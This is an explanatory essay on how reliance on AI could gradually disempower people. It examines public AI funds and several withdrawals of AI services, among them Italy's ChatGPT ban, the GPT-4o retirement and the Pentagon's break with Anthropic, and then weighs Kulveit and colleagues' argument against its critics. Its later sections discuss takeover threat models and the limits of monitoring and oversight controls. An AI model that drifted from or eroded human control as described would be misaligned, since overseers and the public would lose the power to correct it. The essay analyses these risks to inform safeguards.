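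Personal accounts such as Cannon's reduce this conflict and protect people from a governor's veto. Dividing Sanders's $7 trillion equally would give each American about $20,000 of stock. But people who lost their jobs might soon have to sell, and the buyers would gain the income and the votes. A ban on selling would prevent this but would also stop people from using these savings in an emergency. Even if everyone kept their shares, millions of small owners voting separately would have little influence over a company, so they would need someone to vote on their behalf.

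Sanders's bill would pool the votes under a commission of seven, which would use them to block company decisions that hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* reports that the commission would have sweeping influence over the AI sector and the wider economy. That is a serious objection, since whoever captured the commission would hold half the votes in every large AI company. A president and a Senate majority from the same party would have a great deal of say over who sat on the commission, although the bill calls it independent.

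Trustees elected by the public, or drawn from it by lot like jurors, would be harder for one party to capture. They could set the payments by a fixed rule and publish their votes. They would still hold a lot of power, and few people might watch how they used it. Splitting the assets among several competing funds would limit the damage from one bad board, and people who disliked their fund's decisions could move their share to another. But it would be harder for the funds to act together against a company.

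A constitutional right would protect the payments from ordinary politics. Sanders's bill is ordinary legislation, so a later Congress could repeal it. Alaska's experience suggests that the right has to cover the payment as well as the fund's capital. It should probably promise a share of profits rather than a fixed sum, because inflation erodes a fixed sum and a bad year could make it unaffordable. But a constitution is hard to amend, so a badly designed payment could last for decades.

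None of these designs fully answers Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Property and constitutional rights protect people only while courts uphold them and officials obey the courts. If AI ran most of the police and the civil service, a government could ignore a ruling more easily than it can today. AI systems might also come to make most investment decisions, leaving human shareholders with an income but little control. A public fund therefore needs other protections, such as human judges and police officers who can refuse an unlawful order.

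In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine prefer to prevent the problem by developing technology that keeps people economically relevant, so that governments and companies still need them. This would preserve more of people's bargaining power than any payment could. It would work only as long as people could add something to what AI does alone, since employers would otherwise drop them. Governments can encourage such technology and set up a fund at the same time.

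Setting up a fund early would be safest, even if it paid little at first. Workers can still strike, and governments still need their taxes, so voters are in a stronger position to demand shares, votes and legal guarantees now than after losing their jobs.

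## What happens when an AI service is withdrawn

Workers and voters have more bargaining power over AI while they can still manage without it. Governments and companies have already withdrawn AI services from users, either deliberately or by accident. Each withdrawal is a rough test of whether people can reverse their dependence.

A user who depends on one supplier can recover by switching to a rival. If the supplier of a hospital's scan-reading system went bankrupt, for example, the hospital might have a rival's system running within weeks. But a user who depends on AI as such can recover only if people take the work back, however many suppliers there are. If doctors discovered a serious flaw in every scan-reading system and had to switch them all off, the hospital would need people to read the scans.

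Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, because they may keep the power to decide, ways to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Most withdrawals so far have tested whether people could switch to another AI system, and they provide much less evidence about whether people could do the work themselves.

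### Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT, which was then four months old. The authority said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train the chatbot. Some Italian programmers complained online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine. The authority lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

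The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban using GitHub, a website that stores programmers' code and records every change they make. Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), compared more than 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. In the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation became about 50 per cent less likely to publish a release, a version of a program ready for others to use. After that, they published as often as before. People in Italy also searched more for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, and made more use of Tor, which hides a user's location. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought the programmers had probably lost time getting round the ban.

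The 50 per cent fall was small in absolute terms, because only about one in 40 of these users published a release on an average day. Their total activity on GitHub did not measurably change, and users who listed no organisation showed no effect.

A year later the two economists replaced the paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which no longer supports the original main finding. They studied over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and found no overall change in output. Programmers with newer accounts did better without ChatGPT. For two working days they were about 10 per cent more likely to produce something, and project owners accepted more of the changes they proposed, but the advantage then shrank.

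ChatGPT may have been holding the less experienced users back with wrong answers. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which it answered 52 per cent of 517 programming questions incorrectly, and people missed the errors 39 per cent of the time. ChatGPT may also have distracted the less experienced users. Kreitmeir and Raschky put anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 in this group, so it probably included some skilled programmers.

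The one sign of a loss was that Italian users became about a third less likely to close an issue, which usually means fixing a reported bug or finishing a small task. However, only 1.4 per cent of users closed an issue on an average day, and Kreitmeir and Raschky do not list the decline among the results that held up after they corrected for testing many outcomes at once.

The ban was a weak test of dependence even on one supplier. It lasted less than a month, and people could get round it in minutes unless their employer blocked VPNs. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built with OpenAI's technology, remained available throughout. We therefore can't tell from the study how the programmers would have managed without AI, although nearly all of them had learned to program before ChatGPT existed.

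### Chatbots that people had grown attached to

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Some users protested fiercely, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI (2026) explains that some subscribers had wanted more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas off GPT-4o, and that they preferred its manner. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that manner as people-pleasing and reports that some users had become attached to it.

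OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1 per cent of users chose it on a given day, though that would still be 100,000 people if ChatGPT had 100 million users. The figure also leaves out anyone who missed the model but did not pay for a subscription. The second removal angered users again, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI sparks fresh fury by retiring GPT-4o model again*, and some tried to build their own versions, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision, and in March it retired several newer models as well.

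For ordinary tasks, these users depended on at most one supplier, and either GPT-5 or a rival could do the work. People attached to GPT-4o itself could get a better chatbot from another company, but not the one they missed. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, programmers could still reach GPT-4o through the company's interface for software developers. Even a home-made version might therefore depend on OpenAI.

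OpenAI could easily reverse its first decision because it still had the model and the money to run it, but a bankrupt company may have neither. Character.AI, whose users talk to AI characters as companions, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had once been worth more than $1 billion and faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction for just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

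Character.AI says the service will keep running, so most adults may lose only their say over who holds their conversations. The buyer will receive those conversations, although 42 state attorneys general objected to their sale. The company will not transfer the accounts or data of anyone under 18, and those users are likely to lose the service permanently. Given the lawsuits, some of them may be safer without it.

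### The US government's break with Anthropic

Anthropic's Claude was the first AI model approved for the American military's classified networks, in late 2024. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain.

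Reports differ on how much time the agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) describes a six-month phase-out for agencies that used them. According to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, only the Pentagon had six months, and most agencies had to stop at once.

Many civilian agencies stopped using Anthropic within days. The table draws on FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*, and on Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* for the State Department's replacement model.

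| Agency | How it used Claude | What it did after the order |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | About 100 engineers wrote code with it | Moved them "easily" to OpenAI's and Google's tools |
| State Department | One of several models behind a chatbot with thousands of users | Switched the chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 |
| Office of Personnel Management | Summaries, drafting and help with decisions, still in testing | Stopped, and expected no effect on its work |
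| Health and Human Services | Available across the department | Cut off access, then asked its divisions to work out what depended on Anthropic |
| NASA | One trial chatbot and another in preparation | Promised to finish within six months |

The State Department switched quickly because it had built its chatbot to run on several models. Its staff may still have noticed the difference, since OpenAI had removed the replacement model, GPT-4.1, from ChatGPT as outdated two weeks earlier. NASA may not have had an alternative model ready for its chatbots.

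Some agencies may not have known how much they depended on Claude. FedScoop checked the published lists of 20 agencies and found that about half mentioned Claude or Anthropic, but some lists do not say which model a tool contains. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, used Claude to review possible cyberattacks through one company's product, which ran on another company's cloud. An agency could easily buy two tools as backups for each other without realising that both relied on the same model.

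The Pentagon had a much harder time. Installing a different model takes only minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but staff had built their work around the old one. Maven, a system that analyses intelligence and helps select targets, contained many instructions and automated tasks that its maker, Palantir, had built with Anthropic's coding tool. Replacement software also had to pass security checks. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (March 2026) reported an estimate by Joe Saunders, head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, that certifying a new system could take 12 to 18 months.

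Some staff were slow to comply because they thought Claude was better than its rivals or expected the two sides to settle. An official told the same reporters that people had gone back to searching large datasets by hand, using tools such as Microsoft Excel. This is the clearest evidence in any of these cases that people could still do the work without AI, but nobody reported how much slower they were or how much work they left undone.

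The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that by September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to others (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October the Pentagon confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's products and moved to other models (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*). Several sources told the BBC that the military had used Claude until about then, including in operations against Iran. *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the BBC's reporting, gives the original deadline as the end of August.

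The Pentagon took just over seven months, about five weeks longer than Trump had allowed but far less than Saunders had estimated. OpenAI helped by agreeing, within hours of the blacklisting, to supply classified networks. Michael said that soldiers who used Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", but he had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had good reason to present the change as a success. The contractors who predicted long delays also had an interest, since they earned money from the existing systems.

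The withdrawal has partly held. A federal judge struck down the blacklisting in late August (Weinger, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). The ruling also blocked the order to other agencies but left the Pentagon free to choose a different supplier (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026). The government had also relied on a second law, and in a separate case about that law, an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting in September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

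Almost everything the agencies reported concerns dependence on a supplier. Michael said that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever it thought of Anthropic. The Pentagon kept Claude running until the replacements were ready, so its commanders never had to manage without AI. A long phase-out is a sensible way to protect important work, but it also meant that nobody learned whether the staff could have done that work without AI.

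Switching to another model could also let more errors through at first, even if the new model is better. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people come to trust machines too much, told Scientific American that users had learned through trial and error which of Claude's answers to check. A new model makes different mistakes, and for a while people will keep looking for the old ones.

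The ability to switch also affects who sets the rules. The Pentagon could refuse Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons because rivals to Claude were available. If it had been unable to replace Claude, it might have had to accept them. People who wanted those limits may therefore wish the military had been more dependent. But OpenAI added protections against surveillance to its own agreement after a public backlash, so a supplier can still win some conditions when customers have a choice.

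### When rivals fail together

Outages are more sudden than bans and retirements, since users don't get six months' notice. On 10 June 2025, a faulty server update disrupted ChatGPT for more than ten hours. People who urgently needed a chatbot that day could use a competing service.

On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, distributed a faulty file to its own machines. ChatGPT and Claude both became unavailable to many users. Cloudflare says it took about three hours to restore most traffic. A business that had paid for both chatbots so that one could replace the other might have lost both at once, because they shared a supplier it had never dealt with.

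The November outage still involved dependence on suppliers, because a chatbot that did not use Cloudflare could have filled the gap. But for those three hours, a business without such a chatbot could do only what its staff could do alone, just like a business that depended on AI in general. Most businesses could wait that long, so the outage is weak evidence of how a week without AI would affect them.

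Many AI services could be lost at once for a longer period if attackers exploited a weakness that several models share, or if a serious accident led regulators to order companies to switch off every model above a certain level of ability. Switching to a rival's service would not help in either case, just as a second air conditioner does not help during a blackout.

### What an early test leaves out

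All these withdrawals happened while people still had most of their ability to work without AI. Italian programmers had used ChatGPT for four months at most. The Pentagon had used Claude on classified networks for less than two years, and its analysts had learned their jobs without it. Their fairly quick recoveries suggest that people can cope with a withdrawal now, but are weak evidence of what would happen in 2040.

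Staff turnover alone could change the result. If an agency loses 8 per cent of its analysts each year and replaces them with people who have always used AI, fewer than half of the original analysts will remain after ten years.

Fallback capacity can also shrink because the work grows. Suppose an agency's analysts can study 1,000 satellite images a day. AI lets the agency study 10,000, and commanders begin to plan operations that need all of them. Fallback capacity falls to 10 per cent, though the analysts are as good as ever. The agency is like a town that has expanded behind a levee. It could go back to 1,000 images a day only if commanders gave up the operations that rely on the other 9,000.

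## Whether many acts of delegation add up to human disempowerment

An agency that can no longer do its work without AI can still get outside help by borrowing staff or copying another agency's methods, and a parliament can order it to change. Kulveit and colleagues ask what would happen if most institutions reached that state together. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence over society, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned it. A researcher quoted in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026) calls this "a civilization-scale problem".

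### The argument in six premises

Kulveit and colleagues make six claims, which amount to the following:

1. Economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly without trying, because these systems cannot run without human work and thought.
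3. If AI takes over that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
4. Where a system already rewards harm to people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so damage in one can spread to the rest.
6. If enough of them drift far enough, people lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps until they cannot even keep themselves alive.

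The second premise matters most. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70 per cent of national output and workers' pay is about 60 per cent, so people both make and buy most of what the economy produces. A company that wants to grow has to hire some of them and please others, even if its owners don't care about either group. Governments have similar reasons to look after taxpayers and soldiers.

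Culture also depends on people, since a recipe or a religion spreads only if people take it up. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, shared and acted on ideas among themselves, an idea could keep spreading no matter how badly it harmed its human followers.

The first premise may overstate how much existing institutions respond to ordinary people. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 policy questions and found that when most Americans disagreed with the wealthy or with organised interests, the majority usually lost. If votes already count for so little, ordinary people have less influence to lose. But a larger share of the influence they do have may then come from their work, which AI could replace.

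### Why institutions would keep delegating

Companies that insist on human oversight may be slower and more expensive than rivals without it. Kulveit and colleagues cite Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who describe how automation could spread from firm to firm. An automated company can close a deal faster with another automated company than with one whose managers have to meet first, so firms with human managers lose customers.

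Competition can shift control from people to AI even if no manager changes their mind about delegating. Suppose half of an industry keeps people in charge and grows by 2 per cent a year, while the other half delegates to AI and grows by 6 per cent. The firms with people in charge would have 32 per cent of the industry after 20 years and 13 per cent after 50. Governments face similar pressure from rival states, especially in defence.

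People may also stop learning a skill before AI can replace it. Suppose a qualification costs $100,000 and raises pay by $10,000 a year. Over a 30-year career, it brings in $300,000. But a student who expects AI to take over the job in eight years will expect only $80,000 from it, and has good reason to study something else. If many students think the same way, employers will run short of qualified people and buy AI sooner, which makes the students' forecast more likely to come true even if it was wrong at first.

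Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions' influence on one another can do harm as easily as good, so healthy institutions may not correct failing ones. Governments regulate companies, and voters and the press restrain governments, but tobacco companies used their money for decades to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking.

A correction can also move the problem elsewhere. If, to protect citizens from manipulation, a government controlled what AI systems could publish, it would gain power over what citizens hear about the government. Giving voters more direct control of the state would make it easier for AI-made propaganda to affect the law. And an institution that should be correcting others may be delegating its own work to AI for the same reasons they are.

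The tobacco example offers some encouragement, because many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and restricted advertising, and smoking fell. The correction was slow, and many people died in the meantime. It depended on doctors, officials and campaigners who could investigate the tobacco companies and had their own reasons to oppose them. Kulveit and colleagues fear a society in which few such people still have any influence.

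### How one sensible delegation leads to the next

The comparison with maladaptation applies to the third premise. Many delegations that reduce the need for human work could be reasonable responses to AI that others already use and still make the next delegation harder to refuse. Kulveit and colleagues apply "maladaptive" to culture, so extending it to delegation is an inference from their argument.

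Suppose landlords' lawyers start using AI to draft leases, and drafting becomes so cheap that leases grow from 10 pages to 200. A volunteer at a tenants' charity who takes three minutes to read a page could check 80 of the old leases in a working week, but only four of the new ones. The charity therefore buys an AI system to read them. This is a good decision because most of its tenants would otherwise sign terms that nobody on their side had read.

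Once both sides use AI, neither has much trouble with long leases, so lawyers have little reason to shorten them. The courts soon need AI as well. The charity could have managed without AI when leases were 10 pages long, but if it gave up AI now, it would have to turn most tenants away. Kulveit and colleagues expect something like this to happen to the law as a whole, until people need AI to understand it, much as they now need lawyers to deal with it.

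The charity is adapting to AI, but its purchase becomes maladaptation if it helps to produce a legal system that tenants cannot challenge. The charity cannot prevent this on its own by refusing to buy, because the leases would stay long and its tenants would be worse off. A law that limited leases to 10 pages would remove the pressure on everyone, including landlords, who could no longer gain an advantage from long leases.

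Delegation also becomes harder to undo when people reorganise their work around it. In *Will AI Harm Us?*, Skorburg (2026) worries more about this reorganisation than about an AI rebellion. Today's AI agents can do a lot but are still unreliable, and Skorburg expects that most ways of making them reliable will involve redesigning human work to suit them.

The electrification of American factories shows how such a redesign can cause lock-in. Factories gained little from electric motors for decades, until owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. By then, going back to steam would have meant rebuilding the factory. Few people regret that change, so lock-in alone does not make a delegation maladaptive. But it makes a serious fault much harder to correct if people discover one later.

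### Growing richer while losing influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people keep or increase their wealth but direct a shrinking share of what society does. The paper compares this to Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but little influence over the countries around them. In the absolute case, people struggle to meet basic needs despite living in a rich economy.

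Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people decide how to use 90 of them, while AI systems direct the rest. Later it produces 1,000 units, of which people direct 200. If the population has not grown, the average person is more than twice as rich, but humanity's share of economic decisions has fallen from 90 to 20 per cent.

This could turn into absolute disempowerment if AI companies need the same land and energy as people. Suppose people originally spent 45 of their 90 units on housing, food and heating. If demand from AI makes these things five times as expensive, the same amounts would cost 225, more than the 200 units people now have. They could afford less housing, food and heating than before, although their income had more than doubled.

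*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares the argument with three ways Bales thinks an AI takeover could disempower people. AI systems could dominate people directly, incapacitate them by undermining their power to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the main part in deciding humanity's future. Relative disempowerment resembles disenfranchisement and absolute disempowerment resembles incapacitation, but neither relative nor absolute disempowerment requires AI systems to dominate anyone on purpose.

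Many people would accept relative disempowerment in exchange for comfort. Most citizens already have almost no say in how their country's economy develops, and a long, healthy life may matter more to them. Kulveit and colleagues object that humanity would lose the chance to choose its own future, even if nobody's living standards fell. The comfort also might not last, because people who had lost their influence could do little to defend it. Owning shares may not protect them. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of the country's wealth before the Industrial Revolution but still lost power to entrepreneurs.

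They think the loss could be permanent because people would also lose their usual ways of reversing it. Past regimes needed the people they ruled, so a government that treated them badly enough eventually weakened itself. A society that ran on AI might not have this limit. The change would also be global, so no unaffected country would be left to offer help or serve as a model. And people might not recognise the harm if AI systems supplied most of their news and analysis.

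Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if humanity has lost every realistic means of restoring its influence. One country that still trained people and ran its own institutions might be enough to begin a recovery. Past recoveries are weak evidence either way, because no large society has ever been able to do without its people's work.

### Whether people would resist

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, complains that writers on AI risk rarely explain step by step how present systems could lead to catastrophe. Chin then sketches a path, based on Kulveit and colleagues' account of the economy, in which AI becomes capable of many tasks, companies use it widely, and people lose their jobs and can no longer afford what they need to survive. The sketch shows where governments could intervene, for example by supporting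 people who lose their jobs, but it gives no probabilities.

A chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole. If the first two premises are true and each of the other four has an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 41 per cent chance. If each of the four has a 50 per cent chance, the conclusion has about a 6 per cent chance. Other routes to the same outcome would raise its total probability. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue, without numbers, that evidence for one step does not count as evidence for the whole path.

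Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out most of what people do in response to technology. They describe feedback that worsens the danger but not feedback that limits it. In Jedlička's view, Kulveit and colleagues portray a public that passively loses power, which would be unusual. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be able to organise better than the machine-breakers did.

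People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail, for example, can make customers withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. Jedlička thinks fear of advanced AI could likewise redirect its development before the feared systems exist, a break he calls a "social singularity". AI is also likely to spread at different speeds and with different results in different places, because the European Union has strong protections for workers, the Chinese Communist Party controls both companies and public debate, and the United States relies more on voluntary rules.

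This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment would happen smoothly, but a weaker reason to doubt that it would happen at all. The machine-breakers failed to stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that governments might crush a revolt against AI and end up stronger for decades. He also expects some people to defend AI because their jobs depend on it or they have become attached to it. Their support would be another form of lock-in. He concedes that some paths could still end in the outcome that accounts of gradual disempowerment describe.

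Kulveit and colleagues do not seem to have answered Jedlička in print, but their paper anticipates part of the objection. They believe people can still intervene, and they propose measures such as taxes on AI revenue and rules that require human oversight. But they doubt that such measures will last, because the more a rule costs companies, the more they gain by evading it. If only some countries adopt strict rules, the most powerful economies may end up as those whose people have the least influence.

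The two sides disagree mainly about whether a country that limits delegation can survive competition. If it can, differences between countries are a safeguard, since some people will keep their influence and others can learn from them. If careful countries have to abandon their limits to keep up with careless ones, the differences will be temporary.

### Whether institutions can keep control

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations need time to change how they work. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

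Those figures are more than two years old, and use has grown a lot since. Slow adoption is also weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment than against a sudden takeover. It gives institutions time to notice a problem and correct it, but it also gives organisations time to rebuild themselves around AI and experienced staff time to retire. A loss that takes 40 years may never alarm people enough in any one year to make them act.

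In their argument about control, Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and overseeing it, much as factory workers moved from making things by hand to running machines. An MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026). That fits the prediction, though a job title does not show whether a supervisor can tell when the AI is wrong or has the authority to overrule it.

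They also think that market forces will discourage companies from giving up too much control, because poorly supervised AI makes expensive mistakes. Their example is self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Skorburg reports that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. People who let Waymo drive them are safer, and a regulator can still revoke its licence.

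Mistakes could reverse the outcome in the industry split between the two kinds of firm. If mistakes shrink the delegating firms by 5 per cent each year, their growth falls from 6 per cent to less than 1 per cent, and the firms with human oversight grow faster. But this happens only if careless firms pay for their own mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that companies have often passed the cost of poor safety on to others, and want regulators to stop them.

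They concede that requiring a person to approve every AI decision usually fails. Either the person starts approving decisions without checking them or a less safe competitor wins, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict. They propose less burdensome controls. An auditor can test a system before and during use, a monitor can alert people when it behaves unusually, and designers can limit its access and make its actions reversible. In the few cases where machines have to act faster than people can, such as inside a nuclear reactor, engineers automate only the fast part and people stay in charge of the plant.

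Both sides can find support in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to erase almost $1 trillion of American shares' value in less than half an hour before prices rebounded. Chin sees it as evidence that a system people automate gradually over years can fail suddenly. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers that halt it automatically.

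The regulators made trading safer, but people did not go back to doing it by hand. Such controls may therefore not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Suppose every bank uses AI to decide on loans. Auditors could confirm that each system is accurate, lawful and easy to switch off. The systems' separate decisions could still send most of the money to data centres and very little to housing, even if nobody had chosen that outcome. Kulveit and colleagues warn that society can drift in this way while every AI system does what its owner asked.

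Governments can still influence the total, as they do now by subsidising housing or changing interest rates. So the controls are enough if political institutions still work well, but not if officials depend on the same AI systems for their analysis or on the banks for revenue. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out military AI, where competition between states may be fiercest.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position after another year and a half of rapid progress. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that the pace of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They criticise both people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. For example, clinical trials slow down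 new medicines, but governments may be able to speed up trials while keeping them safe.

The 2025 essay said that people could stay in control of AI without drastic policy interventions. In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues struck a different tone, writing that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". The statements are compatible, since the first is about controlling AI and the second about adapting society to it. But if institutions need dramatic reform to keep serving people, their record with earlier technologies is a less reliable guide to how they will cope with AI.

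Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily checked answers and its progress on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. People will keep some bargaining power as long as open-ended work requires them. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, which could show how quickly the verdict changes.

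### Whether honest AI advisers would be enough

AI might also help people protect themselves. Suppose everyone had an AI adviser that was honest, very capable and loyal to them. It could warn a voter that a popular law would weaken parliament, or show a union how fast its members were becoming replaceable. It could also help millions of people find a compromise, which is normally slow and expensive. People with such advisers would be much harder to disempower by accident.

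Knowing about a danger does not always give people a reason to avoid it. Suppose two competing companies each decide whether to keep people in charge. The table shows what the first company earns.

| | Rival keeps people in charge | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| First company keeps people in charge | 10 | 4 |
| First company delegates | 12 | 7 |

Each company earns more by delegating, whatever the other does. Both will therefore delegate and earn 7, although they would have earned 10 if neither had. A loyal adviser would explain this and still recommend delegating, unless the companies could make a binding agreement. Companies can ask a government to impose one, provided it also binds new competitors, but rival states have no higher authority to enforce an agreement between them.

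Governments have agreed in similar situations. In 1974, Chin recounts, scientists suggested that the chemicals in refrigerators and air conditioners might be destroying the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. But industry could replace those chemicals fairly cheaply. A limit on delegation would be more like a limit on fossil fuels, which has been much harder to agree on because it affects almost everything people produce.

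Kulveit and colleagues partly accept the hopeful view. Their proposals include AI delegates that argue for people's interests and tools that help groups bargain. These could help negotiate an agreement and detect violations. But companies and governments would also have loyal AI advisers, which would look for ways to get more out of the agreement. People would also be delegating their political judgement, and would need some way to check the advice without relying on another AI.

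### Dependence on farms and power grids

People in rich countries already depend completely on others for food and electricity. A large city would be in serious trouble within days of a total blackout, and few of its residents could grow enough to eat. Yet people in these countries are healthier, richer and freer than most peasants who grew their own food. Societies have learned to manage this dependence, for instance by regulating electricity companies and food safety. If specialisation made people more powerful, delegating to AI might do the same.

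The difference is whether the dependence goes both ways. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of buying a coffee, which requires farmers, transport workers and baristas, most of whom work mainly for their own benefit. They serve the customer because the customer has money, usually earned through other useful work. A farmer needs electricity, and the engineer who supplies it needs food. If either treated the other badly enough, both would suffer.

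If AI did almost all the work, people would still need food and electricity, but the companies supplying these might need nothing from most people. Earlier machines replaced particular tasks and left other work for people. Farming once employed most people and now employs very few in rich countries, but those who left found other work that somebody needed. Similarly, a calculator did the arithmetic, but someone still had to decide what to calculate. AI can increasingly do the arithmetic and make that decision too.

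This reply depends on AI replacing human work very broadly. If people keep some work that others need, even in a few large occupations, delegating to AI may resemble earlier specialisation. Ownership of the AI also matters. If the residents of a town jointly owned an automated farm, they would depend on the farm but not on a company that could refuse to sell them food. They could eat without having jobs, as long as they kept control of the farm.

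### Which premises have evidence

Support for the argument becomes weaker towards the end.

| Premise | Main evidence | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Society broadly serves people | People earn and spend most national income | How well it serves those without wealth |
| 2. It does so partly because it needs them | Some research on countries that live on oil | How much votes and laws could achieve alone |
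| 3. AI weakens people's influence | AI does more work, and some learners gain less skill | Whether AI will replace most work, and whether institutions would then drift |
| 4. AI makes harmful incentives stronger | Recommendation algorithms have made online content more addictive | Whether the same will happen in government or finance |
| 5. Damage spreads between institutions | Companies have used money to change laws and attitudes | Whether correction will be too weak or too slow |
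| 6. People lose influence permanently | None directly | Nearly all of it |

The few numerical estimates for the whole process are personal judgements. Critch, for example, gave a 50 per cent chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AI and go extinct as a result, with the loss of control most likely in the 2030s. He did not derive this from data, and other researchers could reasonably choose a very different figure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that even within military AI, no formal framework yet clearly defines gradual disempowerment. It suggests that researchers could eventually detect the process by following the same institutions over time.

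Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking measures such as workers' share of national income, the share of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. Each could be misleading. For example, workers' share of income could fall without people losing much influence if most of them owned stock. It could also stay at 60 per cent while well-paid staff approved whatever the AI recommended. Organisations could measure influence more directly by recording how often people overrule AI, whether their decisions stand, and how well they decide when they have to work without it.

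*Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in how people actually use AI models, and distinguishes it from simply deferring to the AI. Someone may act on their own sincere values and still be disempowered if an AI has given them a badly distorted picture of reality. The paper also suggests how individual cases could affect society. People will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they have to compete with fully autonomous AI. If those teams outperform people working alone but produce work that reflects human values less well, an increasing amount of important work will drift away from those values.

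One formal model covers a single person with an AI adviser. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines an index that can be written in words:

disempowerment = what the person could have achieved alone at the start − what they can expect to achieve now

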